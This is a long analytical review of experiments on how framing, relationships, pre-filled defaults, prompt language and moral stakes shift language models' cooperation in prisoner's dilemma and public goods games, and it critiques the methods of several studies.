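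The friends also differ from the executives in that they are "trying to reach a compromise", while the executives are merely meeting. That phrase is close to a goal instruction, since a player who wants a compromise has a reason to cooperate with anybody. Lorè and Heydari also refer to an explicit maximisation task, so a model in the friends setting may have had to reconcile doing as well as possible with finding a compromise. The teammates setting has the opposite problem, because competing for a promotion gives a player a reason not to cooperate.

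The setting with two industry leaders partly tests whether a cooperative purpose explains the result. The leaders are making a joint commitment, which also sounds like a reason to cooperate, but GPT-4 mostly defected there when the game was a prisoner's dilemma. A cooperative purpose alone was therefore not enough to produce the 99%. Friendship alone may not have been enough either; the model may have needed both. An experiment could separate the two by comparing friends who are just chatting, friends who want a compromise, executives who are just meeting, and executives who want a compromise. Until someone does this, the 99-point gap can only be attributed to the whole sentence about the friends, not to the word "friends" alone.

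### Rivals in a market

Also in 2023, Engel and colleagues studied rivalry by having pairs of GPT-3.5 and pairs of GPT-4 play ten rounds of a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 20 cents each and two defectors 8 cents each, while a lone defector earned 28 cents and the other player nothing. Because the number of rounds was known in advance, purely selfish players who reasoned backwards from the last round would never cooperate.

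In the neutral frame, the model was simply "together with another participant". In the joint enemy frame, the two players could deter an enemy if both made an effort. In the competition frame, they were sellers in the same market. Engel and colleagues ran 200 pairs of each model in each frame and set the results beside those of the earlier experiment with people by Engel and Rand, which had used the same frames. The cooperation rates, in percent, were:

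| | Neutral | Joint enemy | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97.0 | 86.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4 | 99.5 | 75.6 | 41.2 |
| People | 74.3 | 76.8 | 57.3 |

Competition lowered cooperation by 17 points among people and by 58 in GPT-4, but the people played a single round, while the figures for the models are averages over ten. In the first round under competition, both models cooperated at a rate between 50% and 70%, about the same as people. GPT-3.5's rate then rose, mostly to between 70% and 90%, while GPT-4's fell to between 30% and 50% in most of the later rounds. Much of the difference between the two models therefore developed during play, as each copy reacted to the other's last move.

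GPT-4 still reacted more strongly than people in the first round. It cooperated in over 90% of first-round choices under the neutral frame, so the competitive frame lowered its cooperation by at least 20 points. But the 58-point figure should not be compared with the human figure of 17 points.

Although the joint enemy frame can be read as a story about allies, it lowered GPT-4's cooperation by 24 points and made no significant difference to people's. The payoffs are the same as under the neutral frame, but the wording may explain some of these results. The instructions for the neutral frame point out that both players are "better off" if both cooperate. The instructions for the enemy frame omit this and explain instead that a defector benefits from the other player's effort without having to bear the burden.

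A larger problem with the competition frame is that cooperation is price-fixing. If both sellers cooperate, the prompt says they manage to "exploit customers" and share a monopoly profit. Defection means undercutting a competitor, which is what sellers in a market are supposed to do. A model that defects might distrust its rival, but it might just as well be refusing to cheat the public. The closing question also differs. Under the other two frames, the model had to say how many cents it would *give* to the other player, while under competition it only had to pick an option.

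Engel and colleagues tested seven further frames, two of which help to separate the effect of rivalry from that of price-fixing. In one, the players are countries with armies, and cooperating means not attacking. In the other, they are firms bidding for a government contract, and cooperating means agreeing on a high price. Their averages for groups of frames imply that GPT-4 cooperated in about 99% of its choices as an armed country and about 37% as a bidder. A hostile relationship did not reduce GPT-4's cooperation when cooperating meant peace, and GPT-4 cooperated least where cooperating came at the expense of customers or taxpayers.

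GPT-3.5 fits this pattern less neatly. The same calculation gives about 55% for the armed countries and 44% for the bidders, and it cooperated more as a seller in the market (77%) than in either of those roles. For GPT-4, at least, the results reflect the joint task it was given more than how it treats rivals.

### With a human partner

In August 2023, Engel and colleagues brought people into their laboratory in Cologne to play the same ten rounds with GPT-4. The model always moved first, and each side knew what kind of partner it had. Each of the three frames had around 100 pairs.

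In the neutral frame, GPT-4 cooperated in about half of its choices, down from 99.5% when its partner was another copy of GPT-4. The effects of the frames also changed. The joint enemy story now raised the model's cooperation by 16 points, and competition changed it by only 2 points, well within chance. The frames did not significantly change the people's choices.

GPT-4's opening moves were still fairly cooperative. But in the neutral frame 41% of the people defected in the first round, and GPT-4 retaliated. These first-round defectors earned 102 cents on average over the ten rounds, compared with 169 cents for those who first cooperated. People seem to have expected GPT-4 to tolerate more defection than it did, or to have thought a machine less worth cooperating with. Nanni, in *Prompt Sensitivity to Context in LLM Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, describes a separate experiment by Niszczota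 and colleagues in which participants cooperated 72% of the time with other people and 34% of the time with language models.

Engel and colleagues suggest that playing against a different kind of partner is such a strong frame that it overrides the others. This may be right, but their experiment changed two things at once. GPT-4 read that its partner was human, and it also faced a partner who defected far more often than a copy of itself would have. Once two players are retaliating against each other, a sentence about markets or enemies at the top of the prompt probably has less influence than the other player's last move. As Engel and colleagues acknowledge, their data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. They propose showing models sequences of moves that people made in earlier experiments. Telling half of those models that the moves came from another machine would separate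 the effect of the partner's identity from the effect of the partner's play.

### Allies and enemies in generated stories

A handful of hand-written settings may be unusual. Robinson and Burden (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Framing the Game* by having a model write the stories. They gave Llama 3.3 the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, a topic, a relationship (allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances) and a real or imaginary world. They told it to leave out the payoff numbers and describe in words how each outcome depended on both players. Llama wrote 100 stories for each of the 60 combinations. In one story, the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank choose between strict and flexible loan terms.

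Three models from late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 itself, then made the decisions. They had to consider only the situation described and ignore any future consequences. That instruction should rule out the argument that allies need to stay on good terms.

The relationship still affected cooperation. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral acquaintances in 61% and with enemies in 44%. For Llama the figures were 54%, 49% and 40%. The gap between allies and enemies was 28 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama, both much smaller than GPT-4's 99-point gap between friends and executives.

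The topic mattered at least as much as the relationship. Llama cooperated in 75% of stories about global politics in the 21st century and in 26% of stories about sport. GPT-4o cooperated at nearly the same rate in stories about business (67%) and social events (66%), which doesn't suggest that a business setting makes a model selfish. But it cooperated in only 43% of stories about US business. A business relationship alone doesn't explain that 24-point drop, so something else in the stories must differ.

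The most striking result was that when the players were allies in 5th-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated in 98% of cases if the story was set in the real world and in 37% if the world was imaginary. The other two models showed similar drops. Averaged over all topics and relationships, though, GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of cases in both worlds, so this difference can't be seen in the averages alone.

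The fall from 98% to 37% can't be attributed to the word "imaginary", because the two figures come from different sets of stories, with different characters, actions and consequences. The payoffs are supposed to be the same in both sets, but a model put them into words, and the sample stories that Robinson and Burden print show that it sometimes did so incorrectly.

In a story about Apple and Google, the outcomes have happiness levels of 3, 0, 5 and 1, the numbers that the instructions were meant to keep out. In a story about the Eastern Roman Empire and its Persian enemy, each ruler can build an army (A) or invest in the economy (B), and both rulers get "moderate growth" whether they both choose A or both choose B. Mutual cooperation is no better than mutual defection, so this isn't a prisoner's dilemma. Building an army is the selfish choice, since it gives a ruler a better outcome whatever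 the other ruler does. Option A is the cooperative choice in the other sample stories, so if the scoring treated A the same way here, it counted building an army as cooperation.

Even a correctly built story can give "cooperation" an odd meaning. In a Cold War story, Britain cooperates with the United States by increasing its military presence in Europe and defects by giving economic aid. In a tennis story, Rafael Nadal cooperates with his opponent by playing defensively. A model that favors peace, or favors tennis players trying to win, will defect in these stories even if it is just as inclined to share. The three models gave the same answer in 88% of the stories about allies in 21st-century politics but in only 43% of those about allies in the 20th century. Stories like the Cold War one could partly explain this difference, as could differences in the models' training.

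Robinson and Burden also presented every story twice, swapping the letters of the two options the second time. This changed GPT-4o's decision in 21% of the stories and the decisions of the other two models in 15%. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but cooperation fell in the vast majority of combinations of topic, relationship and world when the cooperative option came second. GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than 30 points in five of these combinations. In some contexts, swapping the letters changed its choices more than turning an ally into an enemy did on average. The effect should largely cancel out of the averages because every story appeared in both orders.

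The models' decisions were partly predictable. A simple classifier given only the topic, the relationship, the world and the order of the options predicted GPT-4o's decision 70% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing "cooperate". For Llama, a classifier given a numerical summary of the whole story reached 82%, compared with 74% for one using only those four features. Decisions varied just as much across contexts when a model's response identified the game as a prisoner's dilemma.

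### The same direction as in people, but not the same size

Where the comparison is possible, the models mostly moved in the same direction as people. Cooperation was higher with friends and allies than with executives and enemies, and market competition reduced it. The exception was the joint enemy frame, which had no significant effect when people played each other, lowered cooperation between two copies of GPT-4, and raised GPT-4's cooperation with a human partner.

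The sizes of these effects are harder to compare. The names "Community Game" and "Wall Street Game" changed how often people cooperated in their first choice by roughly 30 to 40 percentage points, while the friends setting changed GPT-4's cooperation by 99. But a name is a much weaker frame than a relationship, so a fairer comparison is with people who play against their friends. Nanni summarises an experiment by Suneja and Das in which people cooperated 28% of the time with strangers and almost 80% of the time with friends. One sentence about an invented friend therefore had about twice as large an effect on GPT-4 as actual friendship had on people, although GPT-4's comparison was with business contacts, who are not quite the same as strangers.

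This is partly because the human figure describes a group of different people, while the model's figure describes one model that answered the same prompt 300 times. If a third of people always cooperate, a third never do, and a third follow the frame completely, the group shifts by 33 points, although each person in the last third shifts by 100. A model that behaves like any one of these people will shift by either 100 points or nothing, and neither result would mean that it is more or less suggestible than people are.

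*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) compared the choices of one family of models with those of people and found that copies of a model cluster around a single way of playing. Raising the temperature widened the cluster but didn't add the other types of player found among people. Only a mixture of differently configured models came close to the human spread. To compare the size of a framing shift with the human one, researchers would need to test many different models and measure how many of them switch as well as how far the average moves.

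### The two original names

Lorè and Heydari, Engel and colleagues, and Robinson and Burden all cite research on how frames affect people, but none gave a model the names "Community Game" and "Wall Street Game". The models in their main results also all predate 2025. Their experiments therefore can't show how the two names alone would affect a model from 2025 or 2026. The friends setting can't substitute for such a test because it adds a relationship and an aim.

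The limited evidence on lighter changes of wording suggests smaller effects. Ye and colleagues compared three descriptions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperation differed by no more than 9 points. However, that figure is an average over ten rounds, while the human effect is usually quoted for the first round.

Teo compared neutral, cooperative and competitive wordings of a four-player public goods game, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024. With all sizes combined, neither the cooperative nor the competitive wording made a significant difference to contributions. But under the competitive wording, larger models contributed less, as one would expect from the human experiments, while smaller models contributed more.

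Teo takes this to mean that only the larger models understood the frame. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a model that doesn't understand competitive wording would become more generous rather than ignore the wording. Any test of the two original names would have to report each model separately, because real effects in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

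## Contributions to a common pool described as a community project

A model has two options in a prisoner's dilemma but 21 in a public goods game with 20 tokens, so a frame can change how much it contributes as well as whether it contributes at all. The average contribution may not show which of these changed. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, OpenAI's o1-preview contributed 9.24 tokens on average, and o3-mini at its lowest reasoning setting contributed 9.28. But o1-preview gave 15 or more tokens in 44% of its decisions and 5 or fewer in 51%, while o3-mini gave between 6 and 14 in 93% of its decisions. It therefore helps to also count free-riding decisions, which in this study are those to give 5 tokens or fewer.

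### Two groups, one with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of the same model play together for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every copy joined one of two groups. It then played a public goods game within that group, with 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a pool that was multiplied by 1.6. Each player also had a second allowance of 20 tokens. In one group, members could use this allowance to reward or punish each other after seeing the contributions. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took 3 away. The other group had no sanctions. If nobody used sanctions, each player ended a round with 52 tokens when everyone contributed all 20 and 40 when nobody contributed.

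The return on a contributed token depends on how many players join the same group. With all seven in one group, a player gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23, tokens for each one contributed. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6, so contributing everything is the selfish choice. One o1-preview agent worked this out in round 14 and planned to contribute all 20 tokens in case nobody joined it.

The experiments ran between January and March 2025 and mostly used models from 2024. Four ordinary models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B) each contributed an average of between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and never free-rode. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, averaged between 5.4 tokens (o1-mini) and 12.6 (o3-mini at its highest setting). People in the experiment the game is based on averaged 18.3.

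The gap exists but varies between models. o1-mini free-rode in 69% of its decisions, while o3-mini at medium reasoning effort never did and gave about 11 tokens. o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning effort, although the highest setting had only one run. Reasoning about such a game can still easily lead to self-interest. In one trial from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), a model's last reasoning step was about "maximizing self-interest".

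### The rules retold

To test whether the wording mattered, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the "community project initiative" version of the rules, described earlier, to the most generous model, Llama-3.3-70B, and the least generous, o1-mini. In this version, the group without sanctions was also renamed the Independent Group and the group with sanctions the Accountable Group. Each model played the new version once, and the researchers compared the results with the average of five runs of the original.

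Llama's average contribution rose from 18.71 tokens to 18.79. o1-mini's average rose moderately, and its free-riding fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the story "did not significantly alter the core behaviors" and that the models' strategic calculations matter more than the phrasing.

If the core behaviour is that Llama gives much more than o1-mini, they are right. But the 24-point fall in o1-mini's free-riding is not small. It is a reduction of a third, and it is not far below the 30 to 40 point difference in people's cooperation between the two names at Stanford.

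The harder problem is that there was only one run. Seven copies made 105 decisions over 15 rounds, and free-riding fell from 364 of 525 decisions to 48 of 105. Chance would almost never produce such a gap if the decisions were independent, but every copy sees what happened in earlier rounds, and one punishment or one early free-rider can affect the other six for the rest of the game. A run is therefore closer to one observation than to 105 when judging whether chance explains the gap.

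Four other single runs, which varied the multiplier and the punishments but kept the usual 20 tokens, give a rough idea of how much o1-mini varies. It free-rode between 67% and 91% of the time in these runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Much of this variation is probably noise, since o1-mini free-rode most when the pool grew by a factor of 2.5, which reduces the loss from contributing. If single runs of the original prompt vary as much, the difference between one run and an average of five has a standard error of about 11 points, and the 24-point fall is a little over twice that.

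That is suggestive, and four runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The data don't establish whether the community story made o1-mini more generous. Four more runs of the story with o1-mini would have cost about $27, at $6.81 each.

If the effect is real, fear of punishment probably doesn't explain it. o1-mini chose the group with sanctions in 28.0% of decisions under the original wording and 28.6% under the story. Under the story, it made the other 71.4% of its decisions in the Independent Group, where nobody could punish it. Only 45.7% of all its decisions were free-riding, so it contributed more than 5 tokens in at least 36% of its decisions in that group. Under the original wording, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 4%.

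### More than a change of story

The two prompts have the same payoffs, but the retelling added several cues that have little to do with a community project. It included the statement that players' success depended on "how well your group collaborates". The original asked players for the best strategy when choosing a group, while the retelling asked them to think about the best approach for themselves "and potentially for the community's overall success". This comes close to telling players what goal to pursue. A business version with the same two phrases might have reduced free-riding just as much.

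The retelling also dropped the opening statement that the model was taking part in a "public goods game". A model trained on economics textbooks may associate that term with the standard conclusion that a rational player contributes nothing. In that case, o1-mini might have contributed more because the cue to free-ride was gone, and any story that left out the term would have had the same effect.

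The retelling also reversed the order of the answer, asking for the contribution before the reasoning. o1-mini reasons privately before it writes anything, so this may not have affected it much. Llama does not, so it had to name an amount before writing its reasons.

Two features of the story could have limited its effect. It still explained how to calculate the earnings, and *GT-HarmBench* found that explicit payoffs push models towards self-interested play. It also gave the project no purpose, such as building a well or a school that people needed, so the test covers the vocabulary of community without any moral stakes.

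### When a model already gives everything

Because of a ceiling effect, Llama-3.3-70B could hardly have contributed more in response to the community story. It already contributed 93.5% of its tokens under the original wording, so giving everything in every round would have raised its average contribution by only 1.29 tokens.

The same framing effect adds fewer percentage points when a model already cooperates most of the time. Suppose a frame triples the odds that a model cooperates. A model that starts at 50% rises to 75%, a gain of 25 points, while one that starts at 94% rises to 98%, a gain of 4. A table of these gains would make the second model look much less sensitive to wording, although the frame tripled the odds for both.

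Averaging over 15 rounds makes the problem worse. One of Llama's agents gave 10 tokens in the first round, 18 in the third and 20 by the sixth. If the others followed a similar path, the story could raise contributions only in the first few rounds. Raising the first contribution from 10 tokens to 15 would add only 0.33 tokens to the average, a difference that would be easy to miss in a single run.

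So Llama's result doesn't show that it is robust to framing. Changing the multiplier also hardly affected its contributions, which averaged 18.73 tokens when the pool grew by a factor of 1.2 and 18.80 when it grew by a factor of 2.5. A model that gives nearly everything at either rate may not be weighing the payoffs much. However, the share it gave fell to 86% when the researchers doubled the endowment to 40 tokens.

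For a model that already contributes almost everything, a better test is a frame that should lower its contributions, such as a story about rival firms. In the experiment by Engel and colleagues, GPT-4 cooperated 99.5% of the time under the neutral frame, so a friendlier frame could not have had a visible effect, but the competitive one did. Models that contribute almost nothing have the opposite problem, a floor effect, because a hostile frame can't push their contributions below zero.

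### One sentence about a pre-filled amount

Redescribing a task changes many words at once, but Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, varied only one sentence. They filled in a default amount in the model's answer, as an online form might, and presented it in four ways. The default doesn't change the payoffs, and the model can replace it with any other allowed amount.

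They used two four-player games. In the common-pool game, each player takes between 0 and 30 tokens from a shared resource. If the group takes X tokens in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025X to the player who took it, so each token one player takes lowers the value of the others' tokens. The group does best when everyone takes 11.5 tokens and earns about 13.2 each. If one player takes 29 instead, that player earns about 20.7 and the other three earn about 8.2 each. When every player takes the amount that maximizes their own earnings given what the others take, each takes 18.4 tokens and earns about 8.5.

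In the threshold game, each player starts with 50 units of money and can contribute up to 30. If the group contributes at least 60 in total, everyone keeps what is in their private account. Otherwise, everyone loses 90% of it. A player can contribute for entirely selfish reasons. If the other three players give 15 each, a fourth who also gives 15 saves everyone's money, including their own.

The seven models included GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4 and three open models. Montero-Porras and colleagues chose models whose providers reveal the probabilities of possible next tokens, which let them calculate how likely each answer was without asking the same question hundreds of times. To get the probability of "26", for instance, they multiplied the probability that the answer starts with 2 by the probability that 6 comes next. They turned reasoning off in the GPT models and told all seven to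 give only an answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering.

Their measure, net pull, is the probability of the pre-filled amount minus the probability of the same amount when nothing is pre-filled. If a model picks 26 with a probability of 5% on its own and 85% when 26 is already filled in, the net pull is 0.80. Averaged over models and amounts, with 26 as the example, the results were:

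| Sentence about the amount | Common pool | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "This value is pre-selected for you; you can change it if you want." | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| "The value 26 has been pre-filled; you may keep it or choose another." | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| "A value of 26 is shown by default; select whatever number you prefer." | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| "The system suggests 26; choose your preferred number." | 0.70 | 0.32 |

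All four sentences leave the model free to choose, but in both games the third led the model to follow the suggestion least. In the common-pool game, it reduced the influence of both cooperative and greedy suggestions. An instruction to choose freely therefore makes the model rely less on the suggestion, but doesn't reliably make it more generous or more selfish.

Some probabilities changed much more between sentences than the averages did. When 26 was already filled in, Qwen3.5-9B took 26 tokens with a probability of 27% under the first sentence, 90% under the second, almost 0% under the third and 90% under the fourth. Anyone who tested it with only the third sentence would have concluded that it ignores defaults. With the same default, GPT-5.1 took 26 with a probability of at least 92% under every sentence, but when the default was 18, its probability of taking 18 ranged from 22% to 100%.

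Montero-Porras and colleagues go further and argue that the wording matters more than which model is tested, but their own figures don't support this. In the common-pool game, the average pull differed by 0.29 between the weakest and strongest sentences. Averaged over the four sentences, the pull was about 0.32 for Llama 3.3 and 0.77 for Gemma 4, a larger difference of 0.45. In the threshold game, Gemma had a net pull of zero under every sentence, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above 0.5. Still, a model's result under one wording often doesn't predict what it will do under another.

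They also say that no benchmark recommends 26, so a model could only choose it because of the default. But a selfish player might well choose it. People in an earlier version of the game took 14.4 tokens on average when they saw no default. Against three such players, the most profitable amount is about 24.4, and taking 26 earns more than taking 18. A model that takes 26 may therefore have found the suggestion reasonable, but this doesn't explain why the answer changes with the sentence, since the game stays the same.

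The default's pull in the common-pool game was stronger when the default differed from the model's favourite amount (0.58 on average) than when it matched (0.25). Some of this difference is due to the same ceiling problem, because if a model already picks its favourite amount 80% of the time, pre-filling that amount can add at most 0.20.

A default of 11 lowered the amount taken in the first round by 5.5 tokens for the models and 1.5 for people. A default of 23 raised it by 3.3 tokens for the models and 5.4 for people, so the models were not consistently more influenced by the defaults than people were.

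A default may also affect a model's predictions about the other players. The prompt doesn't reveal whether the other three see the same pre-filled amount. A model that assumes they do has reason to predict more restraint from them when the default is 11 than when it is 23. An experimenter could test this by stating that only one player sees the pre-filled amount.

### The language of the prompt

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) compared English and Vietnamese versions of a ten-round public goods game. Translation should change the wording of the prompt but not the game. Three copies of the same model each decided whether to contribute 10 tokens or keep them. The pool grew by a factor of 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, so contributing left a player worse off than keeping the tokens, by 6.3 tokens at the lowest factor and 0.3 at the highest. The models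 were Claude 3.5 Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4o, all from 2024.

Cooperation rose with the multiplier in both languages. It usually began at 40% to 60%, then often fell faster and further in Vietnamese than in English. GPT-4o was the most sensitive to the language, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in both.

When the researchers gave the players a cooperative personality, GPT-4o contributed much more often in English than in Vietnamese. When they gave the players a selfish one, it never contributed in either language. Because contributions can't fall below zero, the selfish result isn't evidence that language stops mattering when the model is told to be selfish. The Vietnamese description of a cooperative personality may also be weaker than the English one, which could explain the difference between the languages.

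Huynh and colleagues suggest that English prompts may carry clearer cues about fairness, or that models interpret early free-riding more pessimistically in Vietnamese. It is at least as likely that the models misunderstood the task. In their prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs were penalties, Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have tried to get the *largest* penalty in one of the Vietnamese conditions. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* notes a similar problem in its own prompts, where two of the language versions described the payoffs as penalties but still told the model to maximise its reward.

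The public goods results also come from only 6 to 10 groups per model in each condition. They show that a translated game can produce different behaviour, but not that a model is more selfish in Vietnamese. To test whether the language or the particular translation is responsible, researchers could have several people translate the prompt independently and check that the model can calculate the payoffs in each version. If behaviour differs as much between two Vietnamese translations as between either translation and the English original, the language isn't the cause.

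### What later rounds do to the first one

Many of these figures are averages over 10 or 15 rounds. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, players' reactions to each other can preserve, enlarge or erase a first-round effect.

Suppose a community story raises the average first contribution from 10 tokens to 14. If everyone then gives 90% of the previous round's average, contributions fall in both groups, and by the tenth round the gap has shrunk from 4 tokens to about 1.5. If everyone instead adds a token after an average above 12 and removes one after an average below 12, the group that started at 14 climbs to 20, the group that started at 10 falls to 0, and the gap grows from 4 tokens to 20. If everyone adds a token each round regardless of the average, both groups end at 20 and the gap disappears.

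*Corrupted by Reasoning* quotes an o1-mini agent and a Llama agent that both opened with 10 tokens and explained this as a balance between personal gain and the good of the group. The Llama agent then increased its contributions. The o1-mini agent had joined the group with sanctions, where punishments left it with a loss of about 11 tokens in the first round. It moved to the other group, contributed nothing in round 2, and was still free-riding in round 10. Slightly more lenient punishment in the first round might have led to a very different 15-round average without any change in the wording.

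A frame may also last because agents reread its language. Agents in that study saw their own reasoning from the previous five rounds, so an agent that had justified a contribution as good for the community would read that justification again. The record of what everyone gave also grows, though, and the agent may learn more about the other players from it than from the story. In the earlier experiment with people and defaults, the pre-filled amount changed what people took at first, but the effect faded over later rounds once the default was gone.

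Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, measured how strongly other players can change the course of a game. Groups of ten players run by GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 played ten rounds. Without any intervention, contributions started at around 55% of each player's wealth and typically fell by about 3 percentage points a round. Replacing one of the ten players with a program that always gave everything almost stopped the decline, and replacing two reversed it. GPT-4.1 started with the highest contributions, but they also fell fastest in groups without such a program.

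After the tenth round, Hu and colleagues placed each agent in a single new game with nine strangers and removed the programs. Most agents went back to acting in their own interest, even if they had just spent ten rounds in a cooperative group.

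## Ethical dilemmas and moral wording

In the community story, free-riding hurt only the other players, who lost only tokens. Researchers can turn such a game into an ethical dilemma in two ways. They can use moral wording, for example by calling defection "exploiting the other person". Prompts that differ only in this wording are still payoff-equivalent. Researchers can also add moral stakes, which are harms that the payoff table leaves out, such as a loss of privacy for people who aren't playing, though this arguably changes the game.

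### One dilemma, three prompts

Here is the same prisoner's dilemma in a neutral version, with moral wording, and with moral stakes:

- neutral: "You and another player each choose L or R. If you both choose L, you get 44 points each. If you both choose R, you get 30 each. If only one of you chooses R, that player gets 66 and the other gets 22."
- moral wording: "You and another player each choose to play fair or to cheat. If you both play fair, you get 44 points each. If you both cheat, you get 30 each. If only one of you cheats, the cheat gets 66 and the other gets 22."
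- moral stakes: "You and a rival each run a company that trains language models. You can train on public web pages or on your users' private messages. If you both use web pages, you earn 44 each. If you both use messages, you earn 30 each. If only one of you uses messages, that company earns 66 and the other earns 22."

The points account for every consequence for everyone in the version about cheating, whereas the version about messages includes a loss to users that no number represents.

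Suppose a player counts the harm to its own users as a loss of h points. Against a rival who uses web pages, private messages earn 66 − h instead of 44, so they are worth using only if h is below 22. Against a rival who uses private messages, they earn 30 − h instead of 22, so they are worth using only if h is below 8. A player with h above 22 therefore protects its users whatever the rival does. With h at 15, the payoffs for T, R, S and P become 51, 44, 22 and 15, the order of a snowdrift game, so the player should use private messages only if the rival uses web pages.

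A player who only dislikes being called a cheat might also deduct points for cheating, so a few choices can't show whether a player minds the word or the harm. But a player who cares about the users should deduct more when a million people's messages are at stake than when ten people's are, while one who only dislikes the word "cheat" should deduct about the same in both cases.

### When the right choice costs money

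Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested moral stakes with a simulation called MoralSim. Nine models played a two-player prisoner's dilemma and a two-player public goods game, each in a neutral version and in three business stories:

- Contractual Reporting: two partners have signed a contract to report their monthly earnings truthfully and pool them. Each can report less than it earned.
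- Privacy Protection: two rival AI companies can train on private data or, in the public goods game, underpay into a fund that protects users' privacy.
- Green Production: two rivals sell a household cleaner as environmentally safe. They can use a cheaper, harmful formula or, in the public goods game, underpay into a shared plant that makes an ingredient safe.

(The payoffs in the example above are those of the privacy dilemma in a month when 88 people are looking for an AI service.)

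The other player was a program that either always cooperated or always defected. In half the configurations, a player whose earnings fell below 20 in any month went bankrupt and the run ended. Each model played each of the 32 configurations five times. The prompts gave the models no explicit goal, so a model that chose the moral option was not disobeying an order to maximise points.

Backmann and colleagues scored each model by how often it chose the moral option or, in the public goods game, by the share of the full amount it contributed. All nine models scored higher in the moral stories than in the neutral version. The rise ranged from 8 percentage points for Qwen3-235B (0% to 8%) to 48 for GPT-4o (20% to 68%). No model acted morally throughout, though GPT-4o-mini came closest, at 76%. The models all date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores don't show how current models would behave.

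The overall scores hide a large difference between the two games. Averaging the published results separately for each game gives these scores in percent, with the neutral version first and the moral stories second:

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 → 57 | 32 → 95 |
| GPT-4o | 8 → 50 | 32 → 86 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21 → 38 | 47 → 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16 → 24 | 24 → 73 |
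| o3-mini | 33 → 16 | 7 → 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 5 | 34 → 55 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9 → 13 | 3 → 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 → 1 | 0 → 15 |

On average, the moral stories raised the score by 40 points in the public goods game and by only 9 in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stories had almost no effect on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. o3-mini became less cooperative, although with five runs per configuration this could easily be chance.

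Backmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores in the prisoner's dilemma. First, the public goods game lets a model be partly moral. Second, the prisoner's dilemma has to list the immoral option explicitly, which may make it seem legitimate. They checked the first explanation by counting only full contributions. GPT-4o's score dropped markedly, but those of DeepSeek-R1 and Llama hardly changed, so partial contributions can't fully explain the difference.

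The wording of the prompts may be another explanation. In the privacy and green versions of the public goods game, the model reads an internal notice that the amount required this month is, for example, 93, and is then asked how much it will contribute. This number may bias the answer towards itself, as a pre-filled default would. In the contract version, the model reads that it earned 93 and has to say what earnings it reports, so it can free-ride only by making up a false figure. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, "Zero earnings" is one of the two options given.

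The averages for each story, again in percent and over all nine models, fit this explanation:

| | Neutral | Privacy | Green | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 14 | 19 | 24 | 26 |
| Public goods | 20 | 47 | 54 | 78 |

The contract leads by a wide margin only where breaking it requires making up a number. But some models did more than copy the figure they were shown. DeepSeek-R1 reported all its earnings every month to an honest partner. When the partner reported nothing and bankruptcy was possible, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.3% in all five runs, which is what one honest month in twelve would give.

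The public goods game in these stories is also unusual because the fund pays back exactly what the two companies put in, half to each. Each contributed token returns 0.5 to each player, which is 1/n for two players, so contributing moves money from one company to the other without increasing the total. The only reason to contribute is the one the story gives (a promise, the users' privacy or a clean product). If the neutral version has the same return, contributing nothing there is sensible, and much of the 40-point rise comes from adding a reason to contribute where there was none.

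(Payoffs fell as morality rose, but this follows almost automatically from the scoring. A payoff score of 100% means the most a player could have earned that month given the other player's choice, and 0% means the least. The moral choice nearly always earns the least, so the two scores add up to about 100.)

### Who gets hurt

Most models scored highest on the contract, the only story where nobody outside the game gets hurt, since the payoffs already include the partner's loss. Backmann and colleagues suspect that the relationship matters, because the contract is between partners and the other two stories are about competitors. Lorè and Heydari found that relationships had large effects. The contract also includes a signed promise. MoralSim therefore varies the harm, the relationship and the promise together, so its scores can't be read as a measure of concern for outsiders.

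Play against the fixed opponents shows more clearly what the models were responding to. You may feel free to break a contract that your partner has broken, but reading your users' messages harms them no less because a rival does the same to its own users.

GPT-4o's choices in the prisoner's dilemma fit this distinction quite well. It honoured the contract in 80% of months with an honest partner and 9% with a dishonest one. In the privacy story, it respected privacy in 30% of months when the rival did too and in 61% when the rival didn't, as one would expect from a player whose h is between 8 and 22. In the green story, it chose the safe formula in 61% of months whatever the rival did.

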